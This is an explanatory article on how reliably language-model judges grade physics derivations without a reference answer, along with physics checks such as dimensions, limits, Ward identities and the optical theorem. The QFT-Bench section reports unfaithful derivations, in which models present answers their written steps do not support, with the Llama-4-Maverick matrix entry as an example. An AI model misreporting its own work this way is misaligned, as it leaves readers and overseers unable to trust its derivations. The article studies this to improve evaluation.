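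- Logical fidelity measures how many of the key steps the solution covers and how much of the solution corresponds to a key step.
- Causal connection measures how often pairs of key steps appear in the right order. Random order would give about 50%.
- Inferential progress measures how much each sentence differs from all earlier ones, so a solution that goes in circles scores low.

All three calculations use the reference steps. One could perhaps measure inferential progress without them, by comparing a solution's sentences directly with one another, but Yu and colleagues define it by each sentence's similarity to the key steps.

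To validate the scores, Yu and colleagues asked a physicist and a language model to rate 200 solutions from 1 to 10. Their rubric covered fidelity (whether the physics and the inferences are correct), overallness (whether the steps form a connected chain), and precision (whether each step makes specific progress). The automatic fidelity score had a linear correlation of 0.80 with the physicist's ratings. But the raters also had the correct answer and the list of key steps, so the agreement shows that the program can imitate someone who grades from a key, without showing whether it can grade when there is no key.

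The scores also differ little between correct and incorrect solutions. Fidelity averaged 52.3 for correct solutions and 46.0 for incorrect ones, and the mean of all three scores was 43.9 and 39.7 respectively. Such differences are useful for comparing large sets of solutions, but not for accepting or rejecting a single one. Sentence similarity is also a crude measure for physics. "Integrate over a solid angle of 2π" and "integrate over a solid angle of 4π" are almost the same sentence, but the difference between them is the error in Version 1. Yu and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof that a solution is correct.

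### Penalties for faults in the text

A rubric from applied mathematics needs no reference solution. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that designs algorithms, proves theorems about them and writes papers. The paper's judge scores the mathematics out of 100, with 50 points for logical deduction, 20 for the significance of the result, and 10 each for formal presentation, relevance to the stated target, and consistent assumptions and notation.

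The rules for logical deduction let a proof skip routine algebra or a standard inequality without penalty. A proof loses 5 to 10 points for a suspicious skip, such as "it is easy to see" in place of a difficult step. An explicit error, such as a reversed inequality or an invented step, reduces the whole 50-point logical deduction score to zero and limits the total to 40. Other rules take 5 points off for an undeclared strong assumption and keep the total below 30 for a proof about the wrong target. The claim sheet would help a judge apply both.

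This suits physics better than an error density, because a single wrong factor makes the result wrong however long the derivation is. It also makes the score depend heavily on one decision. The unexplained factor of 4 in Version 4 could count as a suspicious skip, which caps the score at 95, or as an invented step, which caps it at 40. Version 1 could get the full 100 from a judge who misses the counting error and at most 40 from one who sees it.

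The published scores vary about as much as one would expect from such a rule. He and colleagues had three models grade 11 attempts to analyse the same algorithm, under the same five headings. One attempt got 93 from GPT-5.1, 75 from Gemini-3-Pro and 39 from GPT-5.4. The lowest score is just under the limit for a proof with an explicit error. GPT-5.4 may have found a mistake that the others missed, or it may have objected to a valid step; we can't tell which from the scores alone. So even a rubric that needs no reference answer can depend heavily on the judge's ability to recognise an error.

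Physicists would also need to adapt the definition of a suspicious skip, because they often drop small terms or exchange limits without proof, and specialists may disagree about which of these steps need an argument. The order of approximation on the claim sheet settles some cases in advance. In the decay, for example, a solver may drop corrections proportional to μ⁴ without comment.

### Whether the steps support the answer

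In the faithfulness test that Liu and colleagues used on QFT-Bench, the judge must consider only whether the derivation supports the final answer, not whether the answer is right. The verdict can be faithful, unfaithful, or too little derivation to tell. The judge accepts skipped steps if they involve no contradiction, and mistakes if the model notices and corrects them. A derivation is unfaithful if it contains two errors that cancel, or if the model presents a result other than the one it derived.

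In one case, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick was calculating the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix. It worked out one entry as 28h² + 8h, where h is a parameter of the theory, but wrote that entry in the matrix as 4h(2h + 1), which equals 8h² + 4h. The second expression is correct, and so is the determinant the model obtained from it. But the model never derived that expression or explained why it had abandoned the first. A grader could spot this contradiction by expanding the brackets, without knowing the determinant.

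On average, 7.2% of correct answers had unfaithful derivations, but the rate varied widely between models. It was roughly 20% to 40% for Llama models and close to zero for the strongest models. The weakest Llama model answered 31 of the 75 problems correctly, so a rate in that range would mean that about 6 to 12 of its correct answers had derivations that did not support them. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, with 12 models above 95% and the weakest at 41%.

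These rates do not show how the test would perform on an open problem, because the judge's prompt includes both the reference solution and the reference answer. Instructing the judge to ignore correctness may not remove their influence, because any point where a derivation departs from the reference is a strong hint about where to look for a contradiction.

Even with that help, faithfulness was harder to judge than correctness. Three experts in quantum field theory examined 60 responses, four from each of 15 models. Anthropic's Opus-5, the judge in the main study, agreed with them on correctness in 98% of cases and on faithfulness in 73%. For GPT-5.6 the figures were 92% and 67%. Opus-5's 27% disagreement rate on faithfulness is nearly four times the 7.2% rate it was measuring, so the true rate could be well above or below 7.2%. The disagreement rate can't be used to correct the 7.2% figure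 because the two come from different samples. With only four responses per model, the expert check is also too small to show whether the judge misses more gaps in the polished derivations of stronger models.

Version 1 of the decay passes the faithfulness test because its wrong rate follows from its wrong count of final states. The test therefore can't show whether a derivation is correct, but it can show whether the steps are worth checking. If a faithful derivation gives a wrong result, at least one of its assumptions or steps must be wrong, and a careful reader may find it. If the derivation is unfaithful, checking the whole calculation still leaves the final answer unsupported. On an open problem, the grader should therefore send back an unfaithful derivation, or one with too few steps to judge, before checking anything else.

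## How far a judge without an answer can be trusted

A judge with a reference answer mostly compares the derivation against it. Given the correct decay rate, μ²β/(8πM), the judge can find that Version 1's result, μ²β/(4πM), is twice as large and look for a step that doubled it. Without the reference, the judge has to detect that the factor of 1/2 for identical particles is missing.

A judge without a reference answer also can't tell when to stop looking for errors. If it finds none, the derivation may be correct or the judge may have missed one. With a reliable reference, a mismatch would prove that something is wrong, even if the judge couldn't find the error.

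Judges can disagree widely even when they have the reference solution. In the SCALAR study, Niarchos and colleagues gave two judges the reference solution and the same transcripts of 300 runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, attempted the string theory problem. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found a passing solution in about 1% of the runs. The other, Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B, found one in 31%.

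The form of the answer may explain part of the gap. The judge has to compare a long list instead of one formula, because the answer must state how five operators behave under rescaling in two theories and which of them are tensors. An incomplete final answer also fails under the rubric, and judges may differ about what counts as complete. Niarchos and colleagues read ambiguous cases by hand and found QwQ's scores broadly consistent with their own judgment. Changing the judge did not alter their finding that revision improves solutions, but it changed which of the two DeepSeek models scored higher.

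### What a judge loses without the reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the same judges with and without references. They collected 1,200 answers from six language models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and three people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference the judge wrote itself, and with a correct reference written by a human.

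The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The rows separate questions the judge itself answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
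| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

On questions the judges could not answer, their unaided verdicts were only slightly better than chance. Giving them a correct reference largely removed the problem. A reference they wrote themselves helped much less, presumably because it often repeated their mistake. These models are old, and current ones would answer many more of the questions. But an open problem is one nobody has solved, so the judge may well be unable to answer it correctly, as in the "wrong" rows, and the grader has no direct way to check.

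In mathematics, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and inserted errors that should each lower the score by a certain number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Fourteen models then graded them, once with only the problem and the solution, and once with a reference solution and a marking scheme as well. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, agreement between two human experts was 0.76. The best model's agreement with the experts was 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme, and no model reached 0.70 even with them.

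Giving the judge the reference solution and marking scheme raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead, so a reference is only useful to a judge that can understand it. Repeated grading evens out random variation but can't make up for knowledge the judge lacks. Taking the most common of 16 grades from the same model improved agreement by about 5% over a single grade.

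### Marking physics exams, essays and plots

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared AI and human marks on several types of physics assessment. They used five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and also averaged the models' marks to form a committee.

The table gives the Spearman correlation with human marks. Like Kendall's tau, it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The figures are for the committee, except those for plots, which show the range across the three models that could read images.

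| Work | Material given to the AI markers | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam questions | None | 0.70 |
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | None | 0.85 |
| Same | Official solution | 0.89 |
| Same | Deliberately false solution | 0.77 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | None | 0.09 |
| Same | Marking guidance | −0.04 |
| Same | Guidance and marked examples | 0.03 |
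| 1,400 scientific plots | Scoring scale and the student's notebook | 0.84–0.91 |

Yeadon and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly each task defines a correct response. A calculation has a right answer and recognisable steps towards it, and a good plot has suitable axes, units and labels. An essay has no such target, and the human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays, with an average correlation of 0.05 between two markers. The essay results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can recognise a good essay, because there was no stable human ranking to compare it with.

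A score can look accurate without distinguishing better work from worse. When a committee of models was given marked examples, its essay marks differed from the human average by only 3.2 points out of 100 on average, while two humans typically differed by 6.8. The models had learned where marks usually fall but could not distinguish better essays from worse ones. A rubric score for a derivation could fail in the same way, especially on a loosely defined criterion such as quality of explanation.

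The exam questions are the closest match to an open derivation, because they usually require several steps and the AI markers had no solution. The committee's marks were off by 22% of the available marks on average, or about one mark on a five-mark question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the errors may have been easier to spot than a current model's. But the markers had to give a mark without first writing out their reasoning, and in a pilot test written reasoning reduced one model's marking errors.

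On 13 of the school and textbook questions, all five models, grading without a reference solution, gave full marks to an answer whose human mark was zero. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28 by 8.5 metres and 1.8 metres deep. The graded answer was about 4.2 × 10⁶ newtons, which is the weight of the water alone. The official answer, 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, includes the air pressing down on the water. Agreement among models from five companies did not settle what "total force" meant, but a claim sheet that defined the term would have given the judges something to check.

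With official solutions, these unanimous false passes fell from 13 to 2, but unanimous rejections of fully correct answers rose from 9 to 12. Some of the rejected answers differed from the official one only in rounding or wording. A reference helps most when a task has one exact answer.

### Proofs that look complete

University mathematics offers a larger test of whether judges notice gaps in an argument. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems and 48 experts grade them. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Seven language-model judges then graded the same proofs using rubrics that experts had refined for each problem, which gave the judges more guidance than they would have on an open problem.

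DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but it made errors in both directions that partly offset each other. It rejected 12.3% of the sound proofs and accepted 39.6% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, about 677 would be sound and 323 flawed. DeepSeek-V3 would accept 594 of the sound proofs and 128 of the flawed ones, so about 18% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge overall, still accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%.

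The judges were also too generous in some fields and too strict in others. Llama 4 Maverick's scores in combinatorics averaged 0.36 higher than the experts', while DeepSeek-V3's in complex analysis averaged 0.14 lower. Experts in complex analysis often accept standard steps without a written justification, and so do physicists. A judge's error rates in one field may not apply in another.

Changing the rubric had little effect on how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under a rubric for general logical soundness and 0.67 under a stricter one that also penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The experts had used only the general rubric, so a judge that applied the stricter rules consistently should probably have diverged more from their scores. More detailed instructions may therefore do little to make a lenient judge stricter.

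### What influences a judge besides the physics

A derivation's style can affect its score. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an answer's length and tone strongly influenced judges. The order also matters when a judge compares two answers, so Krumdick and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. In the proof study, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to favour proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

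The evidence on whether judges favour their own model family is mixed. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, particularly without a human-written reference. After adjusting for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for the judge's own family, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yeadon and colleagues found that AI markers gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones, although human markers rated the two groups about equally.

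Shared errors could explain part of this disagreement. A model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again as a judge and accept its own wrong answer, even if it has no preference for its own style. A detailed rubric or a correct reference would make this less likely.

Judges can also rely too heavily on a solution they are shown, which psychologists call anchoring. Yeadon and colleagues introduced errors into official solutions, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. The committee's average error rose from 13% of the available marks without a solution to 32% with a false one. The prompt had told the models to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, so they were partly following instructions. Even so, a grader of an open problem should not give the judge an unverified solution, because an error in it could make the judge reject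 a correct derivation.

### When judges do find errors

Current models can find many errors without an answer key. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) had 12 models check calculations from medical physics, such as radiation doses and the thickness of protective walls. Each model received the input data and either a colleague's full working or only the final result. Half the calculations were correct, and each of the others contained one planted error. The models also did similar calculations themselves. The table shows results for five of the 12 models.

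| Judge | Own calculations correct | Errors caught, full working | False alarms, full working | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |

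A false alarm is a correct calculation that the judge rejects. The false alarm rate matters as well as the share of errors the judge catches. Mistral Large 3 caught 96% of the errors in full working, but it also rejected two thirds of the correct calculations.

The best judges did far better than those in the proof study, but their task was easier. The calculations follow established protocols, and 85% of the planted errors changed the result by at least 5%. Rejecting any result outside the usual range, without doing any calculation, would have caught 37% of the errors with a 5% false alarm rate.

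After seeing the main results, Nusrat tested one subtler mistake. The intensity of radiation falls with the square of the distance from its source. The problem gives the machine's output at 100 + d centimetres, but the point to be treated is at 100 centimetres, so the solver must multiply the output by ((100 + d)/100)². If d is 1.5, this factor is 1.03, and leaving it out makes the machine setting 3% too high. The faulty worksheets left out the factor, but every number followed correctly from the formulas shown. Version 1 of the decay derivation has the same kind of error.

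GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 caught the omission in all 20 worksheets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the factor out of all 20 of its own calculations and accepted 17 of the faulty worksheets. When it was given only the results to check, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, because it made the same error itself.

Judges that could solve the problem themselves still sometimes accepted wrong results. GPT-6 Luna included the factor in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the worksheets that left it out. It may have followed the colleague's formula instead of deriving its own. Hiding the working does not necessarily prevent this. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 of its own calculations right but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results with the working hidden. These are 20 versions of a single calculation, so they show that such failures happen but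 not how common they are.

Judges can also find errors that nobody planted, as GPT-6 Astra did in the experts' solutions for TheoPhysEval. But Astra had already solved those problems itself, which is when judges do best.

### Testing a judge with planted errors

Before using a judge on an open problem, a grader can run a similar test with derivations from the same area of physics whose answers are known, planting an error in some of them. Well-known textbook problems are a poor choice because the judge may have memorized the answer, but changing a convention helps. For example, the familiar formula for the scalar decay is wrong by a factor of four if the coupling is μ/2. The errors should include missing factors as well as false statements. The faulty derivations should be as long as the sound ones, because in Nusrat's test they were often shorter, which could have helped the judge identify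 them.

Suppose that a grader prepares 20 derivations and plants an error in 10. The judge rejects nine, of which seven are faulty and two are sound. Three figures describe its performance:

- Recall: it rejects 7 of the 10 faulty derivations, or 70%.
- False alarm rate: it rejects 2 of the 10 sound derivations, or 20%.
- Precision: 7 of its 9 rejections are justified, or 78%.

The grader should also check the judge's reasons for rejecting a derivation. Suppose the judge rejected seven of ten derivations that each contained one planted error. If it rejected one of the seven because of a step that was sound, it found only six of the ten errors.

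Recall and the false alarm rate can carry over to another set of derivations of similar difficulty, but precision depends on how many derivations in the set are wrong. The table shows the same judge applied to three batches of 100 derivations.

| Wrong derivations in the batch | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Precision | Share of accepted derivations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
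| 10 | 7 | 18 | 28% | 3 of 75, or 4% |
| 50 | 35 | 10 | 78% | 15 of 55, or 27% |
| 90 | 63 | 2 | 97% | 27 of 35, or 77% |

The last row is the most relevant to a hard open problem, where most attempts probably fail. Nearly all of the judge's rejections there are justified, but most of the derivations it accepts are wrong. A rejection with a specific reason is therefore worth more than an acceptance. In routine work, where most calculations are right, rejections are the less reliable verdict. Nusrat estimates that if only 1% of calculations were wrong and the seven weaker judges saw only the result, at most 9% of the calculations they flagged would contain a real error.

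A grader can correct for the judge's errors when estimating how many derivations in a batch are right, though the correction doesn't identify which acceptances are false. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, the grader takes the judge's overall acceptance rate, subtracts the rate at which it accepts wrong derivations, and divides the result by the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong derivations. For the middle row, this gives (0.55 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.5, which is the true share of right derivations.

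Twenty derivations are too few for reliable rates. If a judge catches seven of ten errors, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the mistakes a model makes itself, because another model would often accept those as correct. Real failed attempts at solved problems make a harder test. One possible source is the solutions in which Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues located the first false step, particularly the false passes.

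## Checking dimensions, limiting cases and symmetries

Checks on the final formula, such as its dimensions and limits, can reveal an error but can't prove the formula correct. Any correct formula for a decay rate, for example, has the units of a rate and gives zero when the decay becomes impossible, but many incorrect formulas do too.

Calculating whether a condition holds is better than asking a model. SCALAR's diagnostic flags also cover wrong limits, negative or complex results and broken gauge identities, but a flag is still the judge's opinion. Reminding the solver to check doesn't seem to help much either. In some runs, Niarchos and colleagues told the larger DeepSeek model to use dimensional analysis, limiting cases and symmetry, and this had no more measurable effect than telling it that it was an expert.

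### Dimensions

In units where ħ and c equal 1, the dimension of every quantity is a power of mass. Energy and momentum have dimension 1, while length and time have dimension −1. The grader assigns a power to each symbol, adds up the powers in the formula and compares the total with the target quantity's power.

In the scalar decay, every term of the Lagrangian has dimension 4. The term ½M²Φ² contains two powers of mass and two fields, so each field has dimension 1. The interaction μΦφφ contains three fields, so μ also has dimension 1. A rate is an inverse time, which has dimension 1 as well. The correct formula, μ²β/(8πM), has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. Version 2 has M² in the denominator, so it has dimension 2 − 2 = 0 and cannot be a rate.

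The same test works numerically, which is useful if the formula is very long or exists only as code. Doubling M, m and μ must double the rate. If we double them from M = 1, m = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, the correct formula goes from 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.37 × 10⁻⁴, but Version 2 stays at 3.18 × 10⁻⁴.

A dimensional check cannot detect a wrong pure number, so Versions 1 and 3 pass. It also can't detect that a solver has written m for M, since both are masses. It misses more errors when c is set to 1. In the formula for a photon scattering off an electron, for example, writing mc in place of mc² is a dimensional error in ordinary units, but the check misses it when c = 1. Restoring ħ and c first makes the check stricter.

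### Limiting cases

A limiting case is a special value of the parameters at which the grader already knows the correct result, independently of the derivation. For the decay, that knowledge comes from energy conservation. At M = 2m, the masses of the two products use up all the available energy, so the products have no momentum and the rate falls to zero. The correct formula gives zero because β = √(1 − 4m²/M²) vanishes there. Version 3 instead has √(1 − m²/M²), which is 0.87 at M = 2m. It gives a positive rate even at M = 1.5m, where the decay is impossible.

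A different limit would have missed this error. As m goes to zero, Version 3 and the correct formula both become μ²/(8πM).

Checking the threshold cannot catch Version 1, whose rate is twice the correct one everywhere, because both rates are zero there. To detect a wrong overall factor, the grader needs a limit in which the correct result is known and not zero. The massless limit of the decay would work if the grader had the rate μ²/(8πM) from a reliable source that used the same coupling. A grader who calculated the rate instead would have to answer the same question about identical particles that Version 1 got wrong.

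### A limit that fixes the prefactor

SCALAR's second problem, about the correlation between a free field's values at two points, has a more useful limit. If r is the separation of the points and m the mass of the field's particles, the correlation is

D = mK₁(mr)/(4π²r)

K₁ is a modified Bessel function, which behaves like 1/x when x is small and falls off roughly as e⁻ˣ when x is large. For a massless field, a much shorter calculation without Bessel functions gives D = 1/(4π²r²). The general answer must approach this as m goes to zero, so the ratio of the general answer to the massless one, xK₁(x) with x = mr, must approach 1.

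The table shows the ratio for the correct formula and two wrong ones. The first wrong formula is too large by a factor of 2, which happens if the solver starts from an integral with 1/E instead of 1/(2E). The second has 2m in place of every m.

| mr | Correct formula | Twice too large | 2m in place of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.602 | 1.204 | 0.280 |
| 0.1 | 0.985 | 1.971 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.9997 | 1.9995 | 0.9991 |

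With the wrong factor, the ratio approaches 2 instead of 1, so checking the limit reveals the error. At mr = 1 (top row), the correct formula is 40% below the massless result, and a grader who expected agreement there would reject it. The mass is small only when mr is much less than 1, so the grader should try several values rather than just one and check what the ratio approaches as mr decreases.

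The formula with the wrong mass also approaches 1, so it passes this check, but it fails another. The correlation has to obey the free field's equation of motion, which here is D″ + (3/r)D′ = m²D, where primes denote derivatives with respect to r. With 2m in place of m, the left side equals 4m²D instead. A formula that is wrong by an overall factor of 2 still satisfies the equation, because doubling D doubles both sides.

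Each condition rules out wrong answers that the other allows. If D depends only on r, obeys this equation, goes to zero at large distances and matches the massless result at short ones, mK₁(mr)/(4π²r) is the only possible answer. Only a few open problems have enough known conditions to determine the answer completely.

### Symmetries and gauge identities

To test a symmetry, the grader changes the inputs in a way that cannot affect the physics and checks whether the result transforms as it should. In the decay, replacing Φ by −Φ reverses the sign of the interaction and leaves the rest of the Lagrangian unchanged. The rate must therefore be the same for μ and −μ, which excludes any odd power of μ. All four faulty versions contain μ², so they pass this test.

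Theories of photons and gluons provide stricter tests because their equations contain redundant information. A photon's polarisation vector ε describes the orientation of its electric field, but adding a multiple of the photon's momentum k to ε changes nothing observable. The whole amplitude must therefore vanish when the grader replaces ε by k, a requirement called a Ward identity.

Photon scattering off a charged, spinless particle illustrates the Ward identity check, in which replacing the incoming photon's polarisation with its momentum k should make the amplitude zero. At lowest order there are three diagrams. In two of them the particle absorbs one photon and emits the other at separate points, and in the third it does both at the same point. After the replacement, and apart from a common factor, the first two diagrams add up to 2k·ε′, where ε′ is the outgoing photon's polarisation.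 The third gives −2k·ε′, so the total is zero. A solver who forgot the third diagram would be left with 2k·ε′. Ward identities are good at exposing missing diagrams like this one, but they would not reveal that a solver had doubled all three, because the total would still be zero.

### Positivity and conservation of probability

A decay rate must be real and non-negative, but all four faulty versions meet this condition. The correct formula gives an imaginary number below M = 2m, which is not an error because the claim sheet restricts the formula to M > 2m.

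A more powerful condition comes from the requirement, which Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, lists among the fundamental properties of physical theories, that the probabilities of all interactions add up to 1. In quantum field theory this leads to the optical theorem. If a Φ can decay, the probability that it remains a Φ must fall by the same amount. The theorem expresses this as

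Im 𝓜(Φ→Φ) = MΓ

The left side is the imaginary part of the amplitude for a Φ to start and end as a Φ. At lowest order it comes from a loop diagram in which the Φ turns into two φ that recombine. For this loop it equals

S × |vertex factor|² × β/(16π)

The symmetry factor S corrects for counting the same loop more than once. With a vertex factor of −2iμ and S = 1/2, the imaginary part is μ²β/(8π), so Γ = μ²β/(8πM). Version 1 would require μ²β/(4π), which is twice as much.

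This test works only if the grader finds S without relying on the solver's treatment of the decay products. One way is to count directly from the Lagrangian. The loop contains the interaction −μΦφφ twice, and the φ fields of one interaction can be paired with those of the other in two ways. S times the squared vertex factor must therefore be 2μ², which confirms that S is 1/2. A solver who believed that the 2 in the vertex factor already accounts for identical particles might set S to 1. If the loop check used the same value, it would confirm the wrong rate.

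| Condition | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of a rate | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Zero at M = 2m | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same for μ and −μ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Real and positive for M > 2m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Optical theorem | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The optical theorem rules out three versions because it determines the whole rate. Using it means calculating the same quantity a second time, which takes more work than checking the other conditions and gives the grader new chances to make mistakes.

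Version 4 passes every check because its final formula is correct. The grader could still find the error by testing an intermediate result. Before the solver inserts the unexplained factor of 4, the rate is μ²β/(32πM), a quarter of what the optical theorem requires.

### A gluon formula proposed by GPT-5.2

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) presents a formula that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed. Two of the five authors work at OpenAI. The formula describes collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, in which one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.

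The textbook argument is that this amplitude is zero at tree level (in diagrams without loops). A gluon's polarisation vector depends on a reference spinor, a two-component quantity whose arbitrary choice cannot affect the final result. One choice makes all n polarisation vectors perpendicular to one another. Each of them must then combine with a momentum, but the diagrams contain at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude vanishes. When the gluons' momenta align in a way that Guevara and colleagues call half-collinear, however, the same choice makes the polarisation vectors infinite, so the argument no longer applies. The amplitude turns out not to be zero in this case. The alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so it does not occur in a real collision.

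A grader who used the textbook rule that single-minus tree amplitudes are zero as a limiting case would have rejected a correct result. The rule holds for generic momenta, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) now states it with an exception for half-collinear momenta. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) finds the same exception for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

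Guevara and colleagues first worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon amplitude has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions in a special region of momenta, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. There was no published answer to compare it with, so Guevara and colleagues tested the formula against five conditions. Each amplitude is for a particular order of the gluons around a ring, and most of the conditions relate amplitudes for different orders.

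| Condition | What must hold | An error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclicity | Starting the numbering at a different gluon changes nothing | A wrong sign between two terms |
| Reflection | Reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ | A term that changes sign when it should not |
| U(1) decoupling | The amplitudes for all positions of one gluon add up to zero | A mistake in some orders but not in others |
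| Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Further combinations of different orders cancel | The same, for more complicated rearrangements |
| Soft theorem | As one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon | An overall factor that is wrong by a different amount for each n |

The four-gluon amplitude is short enough to check by hand. Apart from factors common to every order, it is

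A₁₂₃₄ = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons, and changes sign if they swap places. Renumbering the gluons from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 1 swaps the two terms, so the amplitude stays the same. With a minus sign between the terms, the renumbering would reverse the sign of the amplitude, so the formula would fail the cyclicity check but still pass the reflection check.

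If a set of amplitudes satisfies all five conditions, so does the same set multiplied by any constant, including zero. The textbook answer, zero for every n, therefore passes all five. The three-gluon amplitude rules it out, because physicists already knew that amplitude to be non-zero under this alignment. Given that value, the soft theorem requires non-zero amplitudes for four gluons, then for five, and so on.

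Cyclicity was also not a real test of the general formula. The formula applies to a region where the first gluon comes in and the others go out, so it treats the first gluon differently from the rest. Guevara and colleagues used cyclicity to extend the formula to the regions where a different gluon comes in, so the extended formula is cyclic by construction, as they point out. The other four conditions did constrain the formula.

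The conditions made the guess credible but did not prove it. An internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors then confirmed by hand that the formula solves the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams.

### Nine loops in a simplified theory

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field. One of his suggestions was to calculate the amplitude for six particles in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory to nine loops, one more than the record. Physicists use this theory, a simplified relative of the theory of gluons, to test their methods. Each additional loop makes the result more precise and the calculation much harder. Anthropic's Claude completed the nine-loop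 calculation within about a month, as von Hippel describes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post that Anthropic paid him to write.

*仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes how Anthropic's physicists gave the publicly available Claude model Fable 5.1 a one-sentence prompt and afterwards asked only for progress reports every few hours. The model worked for several days and calculated the nine-loop amplitude by two independent routes, each costing roughly $1,000 to $2,000. The two results agreed on more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Lance Dixon, a physicist at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory who had led much of the earlier work, then verified the result independently.

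Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and others had developed. The solver writes down the most general combination of functions that could describe the amplitude, with unknown coefficients, instead of adding up diagrams. The solver then discards candidates that don't meet known conditions, such as matching a known limit, until only one remains, as von Hippel explained on his blog in *Hexagon functions IV Steinmann harder* (2016). Physicists can encode the amplitude at L loops in "words" of 2L letters from a nine-letter alphabet. At nine loops that allows 9¹⁸ words, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, before any condition applies.

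Published calculations at lower loop orders show which conditions are available:

- **Dual conformal symmetry** is a hidden symmetry of this theory. It excludes any function that depends on more than three particular ratios of the momenta.
- **The Steinmann relations** forbid certain combinations of discontinuities, or jumps, in the amplitude. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping a five-loop amplitude using Steinmann relations*, found that this drastically reduced the set of possible functions.
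- **The near-collinear limit** applies when two particles almost line up. A separate method predicts the amplitude there, and any candidate that disagrees is wrong.
- **The multi-Regge limit** applies at very high energies, where the amplitude must take a known exponential form. Together with the first two conditions, this was enough to determine the five-loop result.
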